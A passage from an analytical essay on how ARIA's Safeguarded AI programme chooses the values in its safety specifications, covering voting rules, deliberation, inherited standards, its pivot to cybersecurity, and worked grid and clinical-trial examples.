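A smaller group may gain nothing from the rule. With ten limits on the list, the right side never falls below 0.1, so a group must make up more than one in eleven voters to block even the laxest limit if everyone else accepts it. People who depend on a ventilator at home are far rarer than that. The rule protects a large minority with a moderate grievance better than a tiny minority whose lives are at stake, so the patient would still need a limit on individual risk that no vote could override.

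The result also depends on who writes the list. If the developer adds two absurdly lax limits, making twelve, the patients can block those two but can no longer block the two they could before. For the laxest of the original ten, the left side no longer exceeds the right side, which is now 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. This weakness is hard to remove. Dong and colleagues prove that, under three mild conditions, any rule that judges each option separately from the others must be a fixed approval threshold, and with a threshold of half the voters, a minority can't block any option.

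They tested several rules on five datasets, including election surveys and people's views on who should get a donated kidney. Majority rule allowed at least one option that a minority should have been able to block in 37 of the 60 kidney cases, and in 50 of 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions. In all 60 kidney cases, a veto rule without a majority requirement allowed an option that fewer than half the people accepted. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems in every dataset.

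This is a good result for the rule, but nobody in those datasets was choosing a safety specification, and the analysis assumes that people answer honestly. Computing the full set of permitted options is also still an open problem when the options form a continuous range, as risk thresholds do. A developer can avoid this problem by offering a short list of options, but then somebody has to choose which options to include.

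The quality of a voting result also depends on the quality of the voters' preferences. Boehmer, who co-wrote both papers, argues in work with Bachmann and colleagues that non-experts will typically need to deliberate before they vote. Someone must also decide how much weight each group's preferences get, and Bachmann and colleagues would leave that to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. Ovadya's work on deliberation and Brill's on voting therefore complement each other more than they conflict.

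### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the strand was going to develop would probably arrive anyway. He already thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant.

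The decision made sense technically, but it left the sociotechnical researchers with one fewer user for their work. ARIA had hoped the organisation running the machine-learning strand would write the researchers' decision-making processes into its bylaws.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second phase of applications in physical systems, which had a budget of about £8 million. It let the existing projects, which had started the work on specifications, run to completion. ARIA moved its applications money to cybersecurity, where it considered the need for guaranteed tools most urgent. Nora Ammann took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that the programme changed direction partly because an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely.

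Ammann's thesis keeps the value question but changes the goal to specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is demanding because it excludes limits that people have put up with for decades without knowing about them. But it's easy to abuse because the endorsement is hypothetical. A developer can claim that the patient would accept a looser limit if she understood the costs, and the surest way to test that claim is to give her the facts and ask. Ammann's plans for the sociotechnical strand include research on accountability and on how people can contest decisions, but no longer include the go/no-go decisions that stakeholders were going to make in 2024.

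By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In 2024 it had left verified software out of its applications call, saying that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. That year it had also said it expected to open a second sociotechnical call around late 2026, with £1 million for research on the programme's effects on society. In mid-November, ARIA's funding page listed only the cybersecurity call as open.

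### Where inheritance leaves little to dispute

Cybersecurity is a convenient place to start, because a developer can often take nearly the whole specification from an existing standard. In its May 2026 call, ARIA gives the example of a server for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections. The server must handle every input as the published internet standard requires, or reject it. It must also never report to an application that it has checked someone's identity when it hasn't.

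The developer has no risk threshold to choose here, because the proof covers every possible input. Almost everyone who uses the web wants the same thing from the protocol, except attackers and perhaps some police forces. The developer must still decide whether to enable an optional feature that lets a returning visitor send data immediately, which saves time but makes it easier for an attacker to resend the same data. The developer must also decide what to leave outside the proof, and ARIA's example leaves out the hardware and the operating system.

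Some of ARIA's other examples involve harder value questions but keep them out of the proof. In one, every output of an AI system must pass through a chain of checks before it reaches the outside world. The proof would show that no output can avoid the checks, but ARIA says it wouldn't show that the checks block the right things. Another example confines an AI agent to the tools and files it has permission to use, and somebody else sets the permissions. These guarantees are worth having, but ARIA won't learn much from them about how to handle a specification that consists mostly of value choices.

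A grid controller needs a safety specification. Its developer can adopt limits that public bodies chose or examined, such as "once in 23 years" and three hours of shortage a year. These are sensible minimum standards, but they don't determine who should lose power first, or how much worse one national blackout is than many local ones. Customers can't opt out of the grid's risks, so they have a strong claim to take part in those decisions.

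Existing standards leave even more undecided for a clinical-trial planner, which might choose each new patient's treatment as results come in. The developer can adopt the existing rules on informed consent and ethical review, and the convention that a trial should have no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good treatments.

Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 70%, though nobody knows this yet. A trial that gives each treatment to 100 people will cure 120 of them on average. If the planner instead gives B to 160 people and A to only 40, it will cure 132:

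100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.7 = 120

40 × 0.5 + 160 × 0.7 = 132

But with so few people on A, the comparison is less precise, and the chance that the trial detects B's advantage falls from about 84% to 63%. To recover the lost precision, the planner would need about 330 participants instead of 200. Twelve more participants get well, but later patients wait longer for the better treatment or never get it. Both designs can meet the 5% convention, so the developer can't use it to choose between them.

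| Application | Inheritance | Deliberation | Preference aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS server | Supplies nearly the whole specification | Could help with exceptions, such as police access | Adds little, because most people want the same thing |
| Grid controller | Supplies minimum limits | Could decide who bears shortages and how to treat disasters | Could choose from a short list of limits, once everyone has a basic protection |
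| Clinical-trial planner | Supplies consent rules and error rates | Could weigh participants' interests against later patients' | Works poorly alone, because most later patients can't vote |

This ranking is an inference from the three kinds of specification, not an ARIA finding. If it is right, ARIA has begun where borrowing a specification is easiest. Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but success with TLS would be poor evidence that the programme is ready for the value choices in those fields.

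### Four safeguards and what they cost

A developer who inherits values can keep a record of where each one came from, give it a review date, offer people a way to challenge it, and check whether a different threshold would change the result. ARIA has adopted parts of the first three, mainly for technical purposes:

| Safeguard | What ARIA has adopted | What is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Cybersecurity teams must publish their specifications and proofs, and state their assumptions. ARIA also wants tools that let people inspect where choices came from | The record should say who chose each value, why, what they rejected and how to contest it |
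| Review date | Cybersecurity teams review their work and choose new targets in eight-week cycles | Each inherited value should expire unless someone renews it |
| Route for challenge | An independent red team attacks each system. How to let the public contest decisions is a research question | People whom the system affects should get an answer from someone who can change the value |
| Rival thresholds | Tools that expose hidden assumptions are a research aim | The developer should report whether the system would pass under other defensible limits |

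The costs below are rough estimates. If a grid specification contains 50 inherited values and each takes two days to trace, one researcher would need about five months. ARIA budgets £2.5 million to £3.5 million for a typical cybersecurity project, so a record like this would probably use a few percent of a similar budget. The commercial cost could be larger if the record puts off foreign buyers.

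A review date adds little work for the developer if she can easily rerun the verifier. Most of the burden falls on the regulator, who has to examine the value again, and on investors, who can't be sure the limit will last as long as their batteries. Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby for a looser limit. Still, a review every five years would have caught the three-hour standard's outdated survey and cost figures well before now.

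Challenges can be expensive because they cause delay. Each month of delay to NESO's frequency plan cost up to £8 million in lost savings, so a challenge that held up a similar controller for three months could cost customers up to £24 million. A regulator could reduce this cost by letting the controller run during most challenges and stopping it only if the challenger shows a serious risk. But this would sometimes leave a harmful limit in force while the regulator considered the complaint.

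ARIA already pays a red team to challenge specifications on technical grounds. It budgeted £2 million to £3 million for this work, not much less than it offered for all the sociotechnical projects together. The red team can show that a specification overlooks an attack, but ARIA didn't hire it to assess whether the three-hour standard is unfair to small businesses.

Checking rival thresholds takes the least work of the four. Suppose the verifier proves that a controller causes no more than two hours of shortage in an average year. The controller passes the three-hour standard and the 4.6-hour limit based on how much households value their supply, but it fails the 1.3-hour limit based on how much small businesses value theirs. Whether it is safe enough therefore depends on whose losses count, and a public body should make that choice openly. If the proven figure were half an hour, the controller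 would pass even the strictest limit in the government's range, 0.9 hours, and nobody would need to settle whose losses count before approving it.

When the verifier produces a number, comparing it with five thresholds takes no more work than comparing it with one. Testing rival definitions of harm takes more work, because each may need a new proof and more detail in the world model. The developer should also run the check before optimising the controller, because the cheapest controller that stays under three hours will probably fail every stricter limit.

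The results can also reduce the work that the other safeguards require. A value that never changes the verdict needs only a short record and an occasional review, so the developer can save the long consultations for the few values that do change the verdict.

### A trial run on the grid

ARIA could try these methods on a real specification before it funds another controller for a physical system. The application teams' work included drafting or finding specifications. ARIA could take an energy specification and ask three randomly selected groups of customers about its limit on shortages. The first group would say whether they accept the inherited limit. The second would use Dong and colleagues' rule to vote on a list of limits written by an independent panel. The third would vote on the same list after several days of discussion with engineers, bill-payers and people who rely on medical equipment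 at home.

If all three groups supported a limit close to the inherited one, copying the inherited limit would be an easy way to get what people endorse on reflection. If the third group chose a very different limit, the inherited one would fail Ammann's test, even if nobody had complained about it. The £1 million that ARIA planned for its second sociotechnical call would probably cover the experiment.
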